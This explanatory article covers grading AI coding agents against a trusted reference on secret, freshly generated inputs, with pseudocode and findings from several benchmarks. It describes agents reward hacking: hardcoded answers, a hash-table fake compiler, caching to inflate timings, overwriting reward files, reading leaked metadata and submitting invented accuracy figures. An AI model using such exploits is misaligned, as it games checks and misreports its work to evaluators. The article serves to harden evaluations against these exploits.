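# Grading agent-written code against a trusted reference on freshly generated inputs

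## What the method is and the problem it answers

Programmers usually test a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. Evaluators of AI coding agents (language models that write, run and revise code with little human help) do the same and report a score, typically the share of tasks on which the agent's program passed. The score is useful only if a program that passes also works on inputs outside the test. Grading on freshly generated inputs is one way to make that more likely. After the agent stops, the evaluator generates new inputs at random, runs the agent's program and a trusted program for the same task on each input, and compares the outputs.

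### Two programs that pass the same test

Consider a small task. Given a list of numbers and a threshold K, return the position and the value of the first element greater than K, or −1 and −1 if no element is greater. Positions count from zero. Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *HPCAgent-Bench*, include this task in a benchmark of 722 numerical routines that agents rewrite to run faster. Suppose an evaluator tests it with five stored pairs of input and output:

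| List | K | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 8, 5] | 4 | (1, 8) |
| [9, 2, 7] | 6 | (0, 9) |
| [1, 2, 3] | 5 | (−1, −1) |
| [4, 4, 6, 10] | 4 | (2, 6) |
| [2, 7, 1, 8] | 7 | (3, 8) |

One program computes the answer with a loop:

```
def first_above(a, K):
    for i in range(len(a)):
        if a[i] > K:
            return i, a[i]
    return -1, -1
```

Another looks the answer up and returns (−1, −1) for anything it does not find:

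```
answers = {
    ((3, 8, 5), 4): (1, 8),
    ((9, 2, 7), 6): (0, 9),
    ((4, 4, 6, 10), 4): (2, 6),
    ((2, 7, 1, 8), 7): (3, 8),
}
def first_above(a, K):
    return answers.get((tuple(a), K), (-1, -1))
```

Both programs score five out of five. The verdict depends only on the five outputs, which are identical, so no rule for comparing them, however strict, can tell the programs apart. On other inputs, the programs can differ. For the list [3, 8, 6] and K = 4, the loop returns (1, 8) and the lookup table returns (−1, −1). The table is right on the four inputs it stores and, because its default is (−1, −1), on any input where no element exceeds K. It is wrong on every other input. Returning stored or special-cased answers for expected test inputs instead of computing them is usually called hardcoding.

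Storing more pairs does not solve the problem, because a lookup table needs only one more line for each. With lists of ten whole numbers between 0 and 99, and K in the same range, there are already 10^22 possible inputs. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of how testers decide whether an output is right, describes Weyuker's treatment of testing and inference as inverse processes. Testing starts from a program and looks for input-output pairs that characterise it, while inference starts from the pairs and derives a program that fits them. On her criterion, a set of pairs is adequate if the inferred program is equivalent both to the program under test and to the specification. The crudest program anyone could infer from five pairs is a lookup table, which is equivalent to neither the loop nor the task. An evaluator also cannot check directly whether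 a submitted program and the loop compute the same function, because that question is undecidable in general. In most cases the evaluator has to test a sample of inputs, and it then matters a great deal who knows which inputs are in it.

### The terms and the method

An evaluator needs some way to determine that (1, 8) is the right output. Testers call this a test oracle, which Barr and colleagues define as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. They trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. The right-hand column of the table above is an oracle, but it covers only five inputs. New inputs have no stored answers, so an evaluator who wants to use them needs an oracle that can produce answers on demand. Davis and Weyuker proposed one called a pseudo-oracle, which is a second version of the program that a different team writes independently,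 perhaps in another language. If the two versions produce the same output, the evaluator treats that output as correct.

The method needs a few more terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | the program the agent submits for grading | the loop, or the lookup table |
| Reference | a trusted program whose output on an input counts as correct | the evaluator's own copy of the loop |
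| Input generator | the code that turns a random seed into valid test inputs | code that picks a length, fills a list and picks K |
| Seed | the number that fixes which inputs the generator produces, and which the evaluator keeps secret from the agent | any large random number |
| Draw | one input that the generator produces from the seed | [3, 8, 6] with K = 4 |
| Comparator | the rule that decides whether the candidate's output agrees with the reference's | position and value must both be equal |
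| Grader | the trusted program that generates inputs, holds the expected outputs and gives the verdict | a script on the evaluator's machine |
| Failure region | the set of valid inputs on which a wrong candidate gives a wrong output | for the lookup table, every input with an element above K except the four stored ones |
| False accept | a wrong candidate that passes | the lookup table, under the five-pair test |
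| False reject | a correct candidate that fails | the loop, if the reference wrongly counted positions from one |
| Flaky case | a test case whose result can change between runs of the same code on the same input | a list with two matches, given to a faulty parallel search that returns whichever match it reaches first |

Only after the agent submits a candidate does the grader feed the secret seed to the input generator to produce a batch of draws. The grader runs the reference and the candidate on each draw, keeps the reference's output where the candidate can't access it, and compares the two results with the comparator. The candidate passes only if the outputs agree on every draw, which is the rule Budanaz and colleagues use. The lookup table above fails on the first draw that contains an element greater than K, unless that draw is one of its four stored inputs.

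A false accept can arise in two ways. The first is an unsound oracle. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct; they note that in general no oracle can be both. A bug in the reference or an overly lenient comparator makes the oracle unsound, and it then accepts a wrong output. The second is that the oracle judges every output correctly, but none of the generated inputs falls in the candidate's failure region. The five-pair test fails in this second way, since all five of its expected outputs are correct.

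### Where the comparison comes from

Testers compared programs on random inputs long before there were coding agents. *An Effective Test Strategy* (technical report CSL-85-8) recommends generating test sequences with a random-number generator and comparing the program's behaviour with that of a simulation. It also recommends making each sequence exactly repeatable, so that testers can locate a bug by repeated halving. Evaluators can still use the seed to repeat a test, and if they keep it, they can reproduce the input on which a candidate failed.

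The name "differential testing" comes from work on compilers. McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998) describes several years of testing C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. To work out what a randomly generated 500-line C program should print, a person would have to follow the steps the computer would take, which is tedious. McKeeman instead gave the same program to several compilers and looked for a crash, an endless loop or a difference in output. This takes a lot of computer time but little human attention.

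Much of the effort went into the generator. Random characters rarely got past the part of a compiler that splits text into words, so McKeeman's team built up through seven levels of quality, from strings of characters to C programs that obey the language standard, run, and print enough of their results for a difference to show. The team found one compiler that crashed on the constant 1E1000 and another that rejected the legal expression 1==1==1. A person had to check each difference to see whether it was a bug. The C standard leaves some behaviour open, so two compilers can disagree and both be right.

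Grading agent-written code uses the same method, but no person judges the disagreements. The evaluator trusts the reference, so any disagreement counts against the candidate. This is convenient, but it makes the grades depend heavily on the reference being correct. McKeeman found compiler bugs every day, and most of them were in the comparison compilers, not in DIGITAL's own. Grading also has a different aim. McKeeman ran millions of tests to find the few whose results differed, and although he suggested measuring quality as failures per million runs, his main product was a list of bugs. The main product of grading is a pass, so the evaluator has to draw a conclusion from finding no difference.

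### What changes when passing earns a reward

Whoever wrote the parser that rejected 1==1==1 presumably knew nothing about McKeeman's generator, so the test had no influence on where the mistake occurred. If a compiler written without knowledge of the test handles a large number of random programs correctly, that is decent evidence that it will also handle similar programs it hasn't been tested on.

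Passing tests is weaker evidence that code is correct once a training procedure, or a search over many drafts, rewards the agent for passing. Only errors on tested inputs then reduce the reward, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones the tests miss. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which agents were asked to write a C compiler and given a set of visible tests. One agent ran the test programs through GCC and stored the results in a hash table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" hashed the source text, looked up the expected output and emitted code to print it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests. An earlier draft from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. The search kept the hash table because it ranked drafts by their score on the visible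 tests.

Collecting the reward in this way, without doing what the designer wanted, is called reward hacking. It does not require any intent to cheat. In the same experiments, Zhao and colleagues more often found programs, such as databases, whose features each worked alone, as the visible tests required, but failed in combination. One of these passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-back ones. Similarly, guidance on cheating in evaluations from NIST, the US standards institute, says that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. An evaluator who accepts this can set aside the agent's motives and ask what information about the test was available to the agent.

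### Visible, hidden and freshly generated tests

People describe quite different arrangements as "held-out" or "hidden" testing. The differences matter most for an agent that can read files on the machine where it works, or whose training data includes old tests.

When fixed tests are visible, the agent can see both the inputs and the expected outputs. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) deliberately built such a setting in *EVILGENIE*. Each agent worked in a directory with a problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that ran them. An agent could write special cases into its solution, have the solution read the answers from the test file when it ran, or edit the test file or the script. None of this requires any memory of old tests. Visible tests offer almost no protection against these shortcuts when they determine the grade, but they are still useful to an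 agent as feedback while it works, and evaluators often supply them alongside a separate final grade.

Hidden fixed tests are stored pairs that the evaluator does not show the agent. Gabor and colleagues set aside a random 30% of the cases for each problem, up to ten, and wrote them to a separate file only after the agent had finished. A lookup table built from the visible cases will probably fail on these, and so will a program that reads the visible file. But the hidden pairs exist before the agent starts, and may be years old. Budanaz and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks counts inputs as hidden if the agent does not see them in advance, "even if they are published". An agent may still know published inputs from its training data.

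SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks, shows how this happens. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated", meaning that its material has entered the data used to train models. Benchmarks of this type are especially exposed because their makers take tasks from the change history of code repositories, many of them public, as OpenAI explains in a later audit of the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The solution to a task can therefore be online before anyone poses it. Answers can also leak through file access. NIST notes that agents working on SWE-bench Verified searched a repository's version history and found information about the code from after the task's starting point.

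A fixed hidden test set can be too narrow even if it never leaks. Gabor and colleagues found three instances in which a program written by Anthropic's Claude Code passed both the visible and hidden tests with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem. The benchmark's test cases were poorly distributed, and the hidden tests had the same gaps because they were a random subset of those cases.

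If the grader generates inputs after the agent has stopped, no file holds them while the agent is working, and no training set can have included them except by coincidence. Generating inputs this late is still far from standard practice, at least for benchmarks that ask agents to speed up code. Budanaz and colleagues compare twenty such benchmarks, including their own. Six keep the deciding inputs from the agent, and three run the final grade on inputs the agent did not encounter while optimizing.

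Training data and file access still matter when the inputs are fresh. An agent that remembers a correct solution can write it down again and pass, because the method grades only the program, not how the agent arrived at it. For an agent that can read files, the useful ones are now the seed, the reference and the generator, rather than stored answers. It could use the seed and the generator to reproduce the test inputs, or it could submit a copy of the reference. Even the generator alone would show it which kinds of input never come up. A narrow generator is a problem even if nobody reads it. If the generator for the example task produced only lists with no element above K, the lookup table with its four stored answers would pass on every fresh input.

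## One grading run, from the secret seed to the verdict

A grading run begins when the agent stops working. The following pseudocode shows its steps in order:

```
def grade(workspace, seed):
    files = freeze(workspace)              # the agent has stopped
    candidate = build(files)               # from source, in a clean container
    generator = InputGenerator(seed)
    for n in range(NUMBER_OF_DRAWS):
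        x = generator.draw()               # sizes and contents
        y = run(candidate, copy(x))        # own process, own memory
        y_ref = run(reference, copy(x))    # only after the candidate has finished
        if not agree(y, y_ref):
            return record(files, seed, n, "fail")
    return record(files, seed, None, "pass")
```

Most of these lines guard against a particular failure. Several of these failures have occurred in real graders, including one that let a program pass after computing only part of its output.

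### From the agent's files to the first draw

The grader works on a frozen copy of the agent's files because the inputs are fresh only if nobody can change the program after the inputs are generated. Freezing the files is not enough, because processes the agent started can keep running after it stops. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) built a benchmark of 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on one codebase. They attacked their own graders during development, and in one attack a background process overwrote the reward file with a 1, which made the step pass. Their graders now run on a copy of the workspace in a separate container (an isolated environment with its own files) and kill the agent's processes before computing the reward.

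The grader then rebuilds the program from its source code, because an executable left by the agent may not match that source and may depend on files that exist only in the agent's workspace. In a clean container, a missing file makes the build fail, which Zeng and colleagues count as a failed step. Rebuilding does not prove that the submitted source implements the required behavior itself. In another of their attacks, the submission contained the official Protocol Buffers compiler as a compressed file and unpacked it during the build, so the graders now look for such code inside compressed files too. Budanaz and colleagues do not require a rebuild and accept a compiled library as well as source code.

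The grader doesn't need the seed until then. An evaluator who picks it after the agent has stopped doesn't have to keep it secret. But comparing many agents on the same inputs requires one seed for all of them, and that seed has to stay secret until the last agent has stopped. The two seeds in Budanaz and colleagues' benchmark exist while agents work, so an automated check confirms that neither is in any container image the agents use.

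The grader should handle candidates that crash, hang or quit early. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write programs for graphics processors. They had to isolate the evaluation because an illegal memory access in a candidate could crash the whole training run. A program that quits after the third of a hundred test cases has made no visible errors, so Zeng and colleagues also fail a step if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares.

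### Separate seeds for practice and the final grade

An agent trying to make code faster usually needs to time its drafts. If the evaluator lets it time them on the grading inputs, the agent can adapt its program to those inputs without seeing them, by keeping whichever draft scores best. The resulting program might be fast at the few list lengths in the test and slow at others.

Budanaz and colleagues use two secret seeds to avoid this. While the agent works, it can send drafts to a scoring tool, which tests them on inputs generated from the score seed. The final grade uses inputs from the submission seed, and the two sets do not overlap. The scoring tool returns only a speedup, never the program's output. An agent can still learn something about the inputs from the speedup by writing a program that sleeps for a time that depends on its input. One agent in their experiments tried this, but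 it could have learned only about the scoring tool's inputs, not those used for the final grade.

The evaluator specifies each routine once, in the Python library NumPy, and the framework derives reference versions in C and Fortran. A file called a manifest lists the routine's size parameters, their permitted ranges, and its input and output arrays. For each draw, the generator uses the seed to pick sizes within those ranges and then fill the arrays. The distribution of the contents cycles through uniform, normal and lognormal from one draw to the next. For the search task from the previous section, the draws might be a list of 48,213 uniformly distributed numbers, then 1,907 normally distributed ones, then 30,550 lognormal ones. Some routines make sense only for certain inputs, such as positive definite matrices. Their manifests specify the permitted values or include a function that creates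 them.

Randomizing the sizes of the test lists exposes errors that random contents alone would miss. Fast code often handles eight numbers at a time and needs extra code for any left over at the end. If every list has 4,096 elements, none are left over, and a program passes even if that extra code is broken. Using different distributions exposes other errors. Lognormal values are always positive, so a program that mishandles negative numbers would pass on them but could fail on a normal draw. Lognormal lists also mix many small values with a few large ones, which makes rounding errors in long sums easier to trigger.

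A run also fixes how often the agent may use each route. In open submission, it may score and submit as often as it likes. In single submission, it may score drafts without limit but submit only once. In blind mode, it gets no scoring tool and one submission. Budanaz and colleagues recommend single submission for comparing systems. They compared the modes using three models with publicly available weights, and pooled the results:

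| Blind mode compared with | Routines | Speedup ratio (95% interval) | Change in solve rate, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open submission | 40 loop routines | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.97) | −6.2 (−13.8 to −1.4) |
| Single submission | the same 40 | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.95) | −5.6 (−9.2 to −2.2) |
| Single submission | 40 scientific routines | 0.81 (0.69 to 0.94) | −8.3 (−17.2 to 0.3) |

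Without feedback, speedups were 12% to 19% smaller on routines that agents solved in both modes. All three differences remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The solve rate also fell in every row, but only the 5.6-point drop remains significant after the correction. Token costs (the charge for the text a model reads and writes) were lower without feedback by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. The experiments included no proprietary models, which may depend on feedback more or less than these three did.

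Allowing only one submission, by contrast, seems to reduce agents' speedups very little. On the loop routines in C, speedups were equivalent under single and open submission, with ratios of 0.98 and 0.97 for the two models tested. This supports the recommendation, since every extra attempt at the final grade gives a wrong program another chance to pass by luck. An evaluator can also keep the final test strict and still let the agent practise. Blind scores and scores with feedback measure different things, though, so a table that mixes them would make the blind agents look worse than they are.

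### What the candidate can inherit from the reference

The pseudocode runs the candidate before the reference so that the reference's output doesn't exist yet when the candidate runs. KernelBench, a benchmark in which models rewrite machine-learning operations as faster GPU programs (kernels), ran the reference first. Baronio and colleagues found that the candidate could then be given the array that already held the reference's output. A kernel that correctly computed only part of its output still passed, because the reference had already filled in the rest.

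This can happen because a program that requests memory for its result often gets memory that other code has just used, with the old contents still in it. Suppose that the task is to double each number in the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9], and that a faulty candidate handles only the first half:

| Situation | Contents of the output array |
|---|---|
| The reference has finished | 6, 2, 8, 2, 10, 18 |
| The candidate reuses that memory and writes the first three values | 6, 2, 8, 2, 10, 18 |
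| The candidate writes the first three values into other memory | 6, 2, 8, then whatever was there before |

Fresh inputs don't help here, because the leftover values are the correct answer to the input the candidate has just received. A stricter comparator doesn't help either, because the two arrays are identical.

The fault is especially harmful in training. Baronio and colleagues gave each correct kernel a reward of 0.3 plus the baseline's running time divided by the kernel's, and gave incorrect kernels nothing. A complete kernel that is as fast as the baseline gets 1.3. If computing half the output takes half the time, a kernel that does only that gets 2.3 under the faulty harness, so training would favour it. They fixed the harness by running the candidate before the reference. The candidate might still be given an old array from the reference's previous run, but that array holds the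 answer to a different input and will normally fail the comparison. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) also lists the order of execution among KernelBench's problems.

Running the candidate first creates the opposite risk if both programs share one copy of the input. Consider this answer to the search task:

```
def first_above(a, K):
    for i in range(len(a)):
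        a[i] = K
    return -1, -1
```

The program overwrites the whole list with K and reports that no element is greater than K. If the reference then searches the same list, it gives the same answer, so the program would pass on every draw. The pseudocode therefore gives each program its own copy of the input. Separate processes are safer still, because neither program can access the other's memory by accident.

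Even with separate processes, the contents of memory can affect the result. *Racer* (2026), which presents a tool for finding bugs in GPU kernels, describes a kernel that adds partial sums into an output cell without first setting it to zero. The total is right only if the cell already contains zero. A grader that starts a new process for every draw may keep supplying clean memory and miss the bug, while a user who calls the kernel thousands of times in one process gets wrong totals. Calling the candidate several times in one process, with a different draw each time, can expose errors caused by leftover values. The same tool found a kernel that wrote 4,096 results for an output of 64 elements. Those 64 were correct, so a comparison of the outputs would pass it, but the other 4,032 overwrote memory beyond the array, which in a shared process could belong to the grader.

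Repeated calls can also go wrong when a program reuses its output memory. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) examined a matrix multiplication that KernelBench's standard check had accepted. The program returned the same piece of memory on every call, so a second call would overwrite the first result. Its recorded speedup of 4.04 times came from this reuse. A grader that checks each result immediately and then discards it cannot catch the problem. It would have to keep the first result, call the program on another draw, and then check the first result again.

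### Timing needs different inputs

When the grade also depends on speed, the grader has to run the candidate more times, and the correctness check may already have given the answers away. This short program shows how:

```
stored = {}
def fast(x):
    if x not in stored:
        stored[x] = compute(x)
    return stored[x]
```

It is correct on every input as long as `compute` is, so no correctness test should reject it. But if the grader checks an input and then times the program on the same input, the grader measures how long a lookup takes. The lookup table in the previous section fails on fresh inputs because someone has to fill it in advance. This program fills its own table during grading, so fresh inputs stop it only if the grader uses each one once.

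Zeng and colleagues deal with this in their 18 tasks that ask agents to speed up existing libraries. They remove the optimized routines from a real library, leaving correct but slow code that the agent has to make fast without changing its output. The grader generates its inputs at grading time and uses different ones for correctness and speed. For simdutf, a library that converts between text encodings, it first compares the candidate's output with an unmodified reference's on hidden inputs, then times each function on a separate hidden set. The agent gets full credit for a step only if the output is correct and the speedup exceeds that of an optimized version the evaluators prepared.

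Separate sets still leave a loophole, because a reliable timing takes many calls. If those calls all use the same input, the program above computes the answer once and looks it up on every later call. Zeng and colleagues tried such a cache on BoringSSL, a cryptography library, and it made one encryption function appear 194 times faster. Their own optimized version was 38 times faster. The grader now changes the input slightly on every timed call.

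The timed outputs need checking as well. Otherwise, a program that detects a timing run, perhaps by the size of its input, can skip the work and quickly return nonsense. Budanaz and colleagues rotate the timed runs through six draws (four in their published experiments), in the same order for the candidate and the baseline, and then check the result. A program that returns its stored result from the previous call fails because that result is for a different draw.

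Checking correctness and measuring speed also call for different kinds of input. Many small, awkward inputs are good for finding errors but poor for measuring speed. Baronio and colleagues found that many KernelBench inputs were so small that the fixed cost of starting a GPU program made up much of the running time, so they enlarged them. A grader could therefore use hundreds of small inputs to check correctness and a handful of large ones to measure speed.

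The timing needs this much care because it decides so many of the grades. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments with nine models, 94.3% of 4,068 optimization steps passed the correctness check. Of the steps that missed full credit, 88.2% were correct but too slow. A loophole in the timing could therefore have changed far more of these verdicts than a loophole in the comparison.

### When one run takes a long time

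Testing on many generated inputs takes little time for a routine that finishes in milliseconds, but a lot for a large simulation. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to speed up 32 whole applications from science and supercomputing competitions, and it uses far fewer inputs. In one task, which simulates airflow around a wing section, every run has to complete 250 iterations on a mesh of 10,216 elements and produce five complete snapshots of the flow.

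While working, the agent can use a public test that rebuilds the agent's program, runs it on typically two known inputs, and reports whether the output is correct and how long the run took. Afterwards, a hidden grader rebuilds the submitted files and runs them on a private set of typically four inputs, and only these runs count. In most tasks, the private set includes the public inputs and others that are often larger or newly randomized for each evaluation. In the wing-section task, the grader changes the airspeed and the angle at which the air meets the wing.

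This gives the agent much better feedback than a speedup figure alone, but the final test is less thorough, since four runs can easily miss an error that occurs only under unusual conditions. Some of the held-out inputs are also larger rather than newly random, so they could in principle leak over time, as any fixed test can. Liu and colleagues partly make up for this by checking more of each run. Besides comparing numbers, the grader requires complete output files and, where a task involves saving a checkpoint, checks that the program can recover from it in a new process.

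They also tested the grader. For two of the tasks, they prepared 14 variants whose correct verdict they knew in advance. All the valid ones passed and all eight invalid ones failed, including four that had passed tests of the individual component. To check the timing, they submitted the original, unoptimized program for each of the 32 tasks, which ought to show a speedup of exactly 1. The measured values ranged from 0.923 to 1.017. Any evaluator can easily run tests like these. If the reference fails when the evaluator submits it as a candidate, or an empty program passes, something is wrong with the grader.

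In Budanaz and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, only two others, AlgoTune and GSO, keep their final inputs separate from those used during the work. AlgoTune covers general-purpose numerical programs, and GSO takes its tasks from changes that programmers made to real software.

### What to record

To reproduce a failure, the evaluator needs the seed, the number of the failing draw, and the same version of the generator, because a different version can produce different inputs from the same seed. The record must therefore include the versions of the generator and the reference, along with the frozen files.

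The record should also identify the machine used for grading. Budanaz and colleagues stored every submission and later regraded the loop routines on different hardware, excluding programs written specifically for the first machine. Of the remaining programs, 583 of 592 for ordinary processors and 493 of 512 for GPUs were still correct. A pass on one machine is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of a pass on another.

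Speed is harder to reproduce than correctness, because running times vary even when the program, input and machine stay the same. When Liu and colleagues scored the same programs a second time, an agent's overall score moved by about 1.5 points out of 100. Budanaz and colleagues run a statistical test on the repeated timings and count a difference as no speedup unless the test confirms it. This changed the result for 215 of 8,764 correct timed inputs.

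If an evaluator publishes the seed, outsiders can repeat the whole run, but later agents can also learn the inputs it generates. The next round of grading therefore needs a new seed.

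## What fresh inputs stop, and what experiments have measured

A program that just looks up stored answers can pass on fresh inputs only by chance. Suppose a task has M valid inputs, and a candidate has stored the right answers to k of them and is wrong on the rest. If the generator draws inputs independently and uniformly, the candidate passes one draw with probability k/M and all n draws with probability (k/M)^n.

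If there are M = 1,000,000 possible inputs, the candidate has stored answers for k = 1,000 of them, and the test draws n = 5 fresh inputs, then each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a stored answer. The candidate passes all five with probability (1/1,000)^5, or 10^−15. On a fixed test whose five inputs are among the 1,000, the same candidate passes every time. To have an even chance of passing five fresh draws, it would need about 871,000 stored answers.

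### When stored answers have a better chance

The result depends on the input space being large. If the task has only 2,000 valid inputs, 1,000 stored answers cover half of them, and the candidate passes five draws about 3% of the time. Over 20 submissions, each with new draws, it has a 47% chance of passing at least once. The evaluator can fix this by testing more inputs per submission, since the chance of passing 20 draws in one submission is about one in a million.

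How evenly the generator draws inputs matters as much as how many inputs are possible. If it produces one particular input 90% of the time, a candidate that stores only the answer to that input has a 59% chance of passing five draws, however large M is. With an uneven generator, the evaluator has to replace k/M with the total probability of drawing a stored input.

The seed must also be unpredictable, because an agent that can guess it and run the generator needs only five stored answers to pass five draws with certainty.

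Finally, the formula counts every input without a stored answer as a failure, but a lookup table usually returns a default for such inputs, which is sometimes right. In the search example, with lists of ten whole numbers from 0 to 99 and K drawn evenly from the same range, the table's default of (−1, −1) is right about 9.6% of the time. The default alone has about an 8 in a million chance of passing all five draws, which is far more than the four stored answers could add.

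In some tasks, one output is right for nearly every input. Fresh inputs can't expose code that always returns that output if the comparator accepts it for every input the generator produces. Budanaz and colleagues audited the tasks they had adopted from other benchmarks and found 18 on which code that ignored its input had passed. They now automatically test every new routine for this defect. On 14 KernelBench problems, code that ignores its input still passes the check used by KernelBench-Verified, another benchmark that hides its inputs from the agent.

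### A speedup of 5,309 that became 20

Budanaz and colleagues also directly compared fixed and fresh inputs on s311, a routine that adds up the elements of an array. When they weakened their protocol by fixing the inputs, an answer written by the model Qwen3.8-27B ran 5,309 times as fast as the baseline. On freshly drawn inputs, it ran 20 times as fast.

The program stored its results like the cache in the previous section, but it identified an input only by the array's memory address and the values of a few sampled elements. With fixed inputs, the timing mostly measured lookups. If the baseline took 5,309 microseconds, the lookup would take 1 microsecond and the addition about 265.

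Here, testing on fresh inputs corrected a speed claim, but the program still passed because it computed the sum when given a new array.

An error of this size can distort a comparison between agents, even though Budanaz and colleagues combine the speedups of solved tasks in a geometric mean, which limits the influence of any single task. If an agent solved 40 tasks and one speedup was inflated from 20 to 5,309, the agent's overall score would rise by 15%, which is about as large as the slowdown they measured when they removed the agents' feedback.

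The program also has a bug that fresh random inputs are unlikely to reveal. Suppose it samples the first and third elements, and a user changes the array [5, 2, 9, 4] to [5, 7, 9, 4] without moving it in memory. The program finds the same address and the same two sampled values, so it returns the stored result of 20 instead of 25. Two independently generated arrays rarely agree on all the sampled elements, so the program almost never returns a stored result in a random test. To find the bug, the grader would have to change an unsampled element in place and call the program again.

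The comparison covers one program on one routine, so it shows how large the effect can be but not how common it is. The benchmark's ordinary runs can't show how common it is either, because their timed calls already rotate through several draws, so storing a result gains little. Automated checks on those runs flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions for manual inspection, but the checks looked for implausible speeds and suspicious code, such as calls to timers. The share of agents that would store results if the inputs were fixed could be much higher.

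### Answers that list the known cases

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models list known cases when the check allows it. In each task, the model gets descriptions of trains and their cars, along with which trains go east and which go west, and must write a logical rule that explains the difference. In the smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A proper answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car", but a model can take a shortcut and answer "train0 goes east".

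The extensional check applies the answer to the trains in the task and compares the resulting directions with the given ones. Both answers pass this check. The isomorphic check renames the trains and cars, keeps their colours and other properties, and applies the same answer. If train0 is renamed t1, the rule about red cars still works, but the shortcut refers to a name that is no longer in the task. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the extensional check and fails the isomorphic one.

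Each model answered 1,000 tasks once, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty. The table lists every model that took shortcuts, along with GPT-5 mini at low reasoning effort for comparison. The last column adds the shortcuts to the properly solved tasks, which gives the score a model would have received from the extensional check alone.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hard tasks solved, isomorphic check | Hard tasks passed, extensional check |
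|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 5% |

On the hard tasks, the choice of check changes which model looks best. GPT-5 nano scores well above GPT-5 on the extensional check, which uses only the known cases, even though nano found a proper rule for only 3% of these tasks and GPT-5 found one for half.

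Some shortcuts were lists of trains. Others looked like rules but named specific cars, as in "a train goes east if it has car0_1 or car10_1". Someone reading quickly could mistake the second kind for a real rule, but renaming the cars exposes both kinds.

About 92% of the shortcuts came from the two harder levels. Helff and colleagues attribute shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method that rewards a model when an automatic check accepts its answer. All the models that took shortcuts had this training or, in the case of OpenAI's models, presumably had it. But two earlier OLMo-3 models also had it and took none. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, and shortcuts emerged in the copy rewarded by the extensional check but not in the one rewarded by the isomorphic check.

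Renaming the objects is a weaker test than drawing new inputs. The wrong rule "a train goes east if it has no blue car" fits both trains in the small example, and it still fits after the renaming because the colours stay the same. A new train with only a green car would expose the mistake. The number of shortcuts therefore leaves out some wrong rules that pass the extensional check.

Renaming does have a practical advantage, because a renamed train keeps its old answer, whereas a new input needs a reference to determine which way the green train goes. The search task allows a similar test. If the evaluator adds 10 to K and to every element, the position of the first match should stay the same and its value should rise by 10. A lookup table that lacks the shifted list fails this test. A loop that wrongly accepts elements equal to K passes, unless the list contains such an element and the evaluator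 also checks the original answer.

All of the tasks are about trains, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary programming. Unlike coding agents, the models also answered without repeatedly running a test and revising their work. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a check on known cases can badly overstate how much a model has solved.

### A hardened environment with four changes at once

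*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested defences on agents that use tools. Thirteen models worked on tasks such as cleaning event logs, training a small prediction model and speeding up a program. A program outside the agent's environment graded the results by recomputing the expected outputs on hidden data. An automatic classifier separately searched each run's record for exploits, including reading leaked answers, tampering with test files and skipping required steps, so a run could be graded correct and still be flagged as an exploit.

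Thaman compared an ordinary environment with a hardened one that combined four defences. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a drop of 5.7 percentage points (95% interval 4.8 to 6.6). The success rate hardly changed, at 83.2% before and 82.8% after. Thaman also tried each defence alone:

| Defence | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes in intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
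| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Less access to files near the task | 4.1% |
| Isolated grader, strict parsing and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

None of these defences replaces fixed test inputs with fresh ones. The random codes tie intermediate files to one run, so an agent can't easily forge those files. Thaman describes recomputation on hidden data as part of the general procedure, not as one of the defences. The fall to 0.8% therefore doesn't measure how much fresh inputs contribute, but it is evidence for protecting the environment as well.

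The defences seem to cover partly different exploits. If each one removed the same share of exploits whether or not the others were present, all four together would leave an exploit rate of 1.3%, and the measured rate was even lower. But Thaman does not report results for pairs or triples, so an evaluator who can use only two defences would have to guess which pair works best.

In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the submission checker, noticed that the checker never loaded the model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file. The checker accepted the submission, but recomputation on hidden data exposed the false figures.

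In another run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain request identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. It found a metadata file that already listed them and copied them into its answer. Recomputing the answer could not reveal the copying, because the identifiers were correct. The grader also could not test the agent's work on another log, because the agent submitted an answer for this log rather than a program. Removing the metadata file from the environment stopped this exploit.

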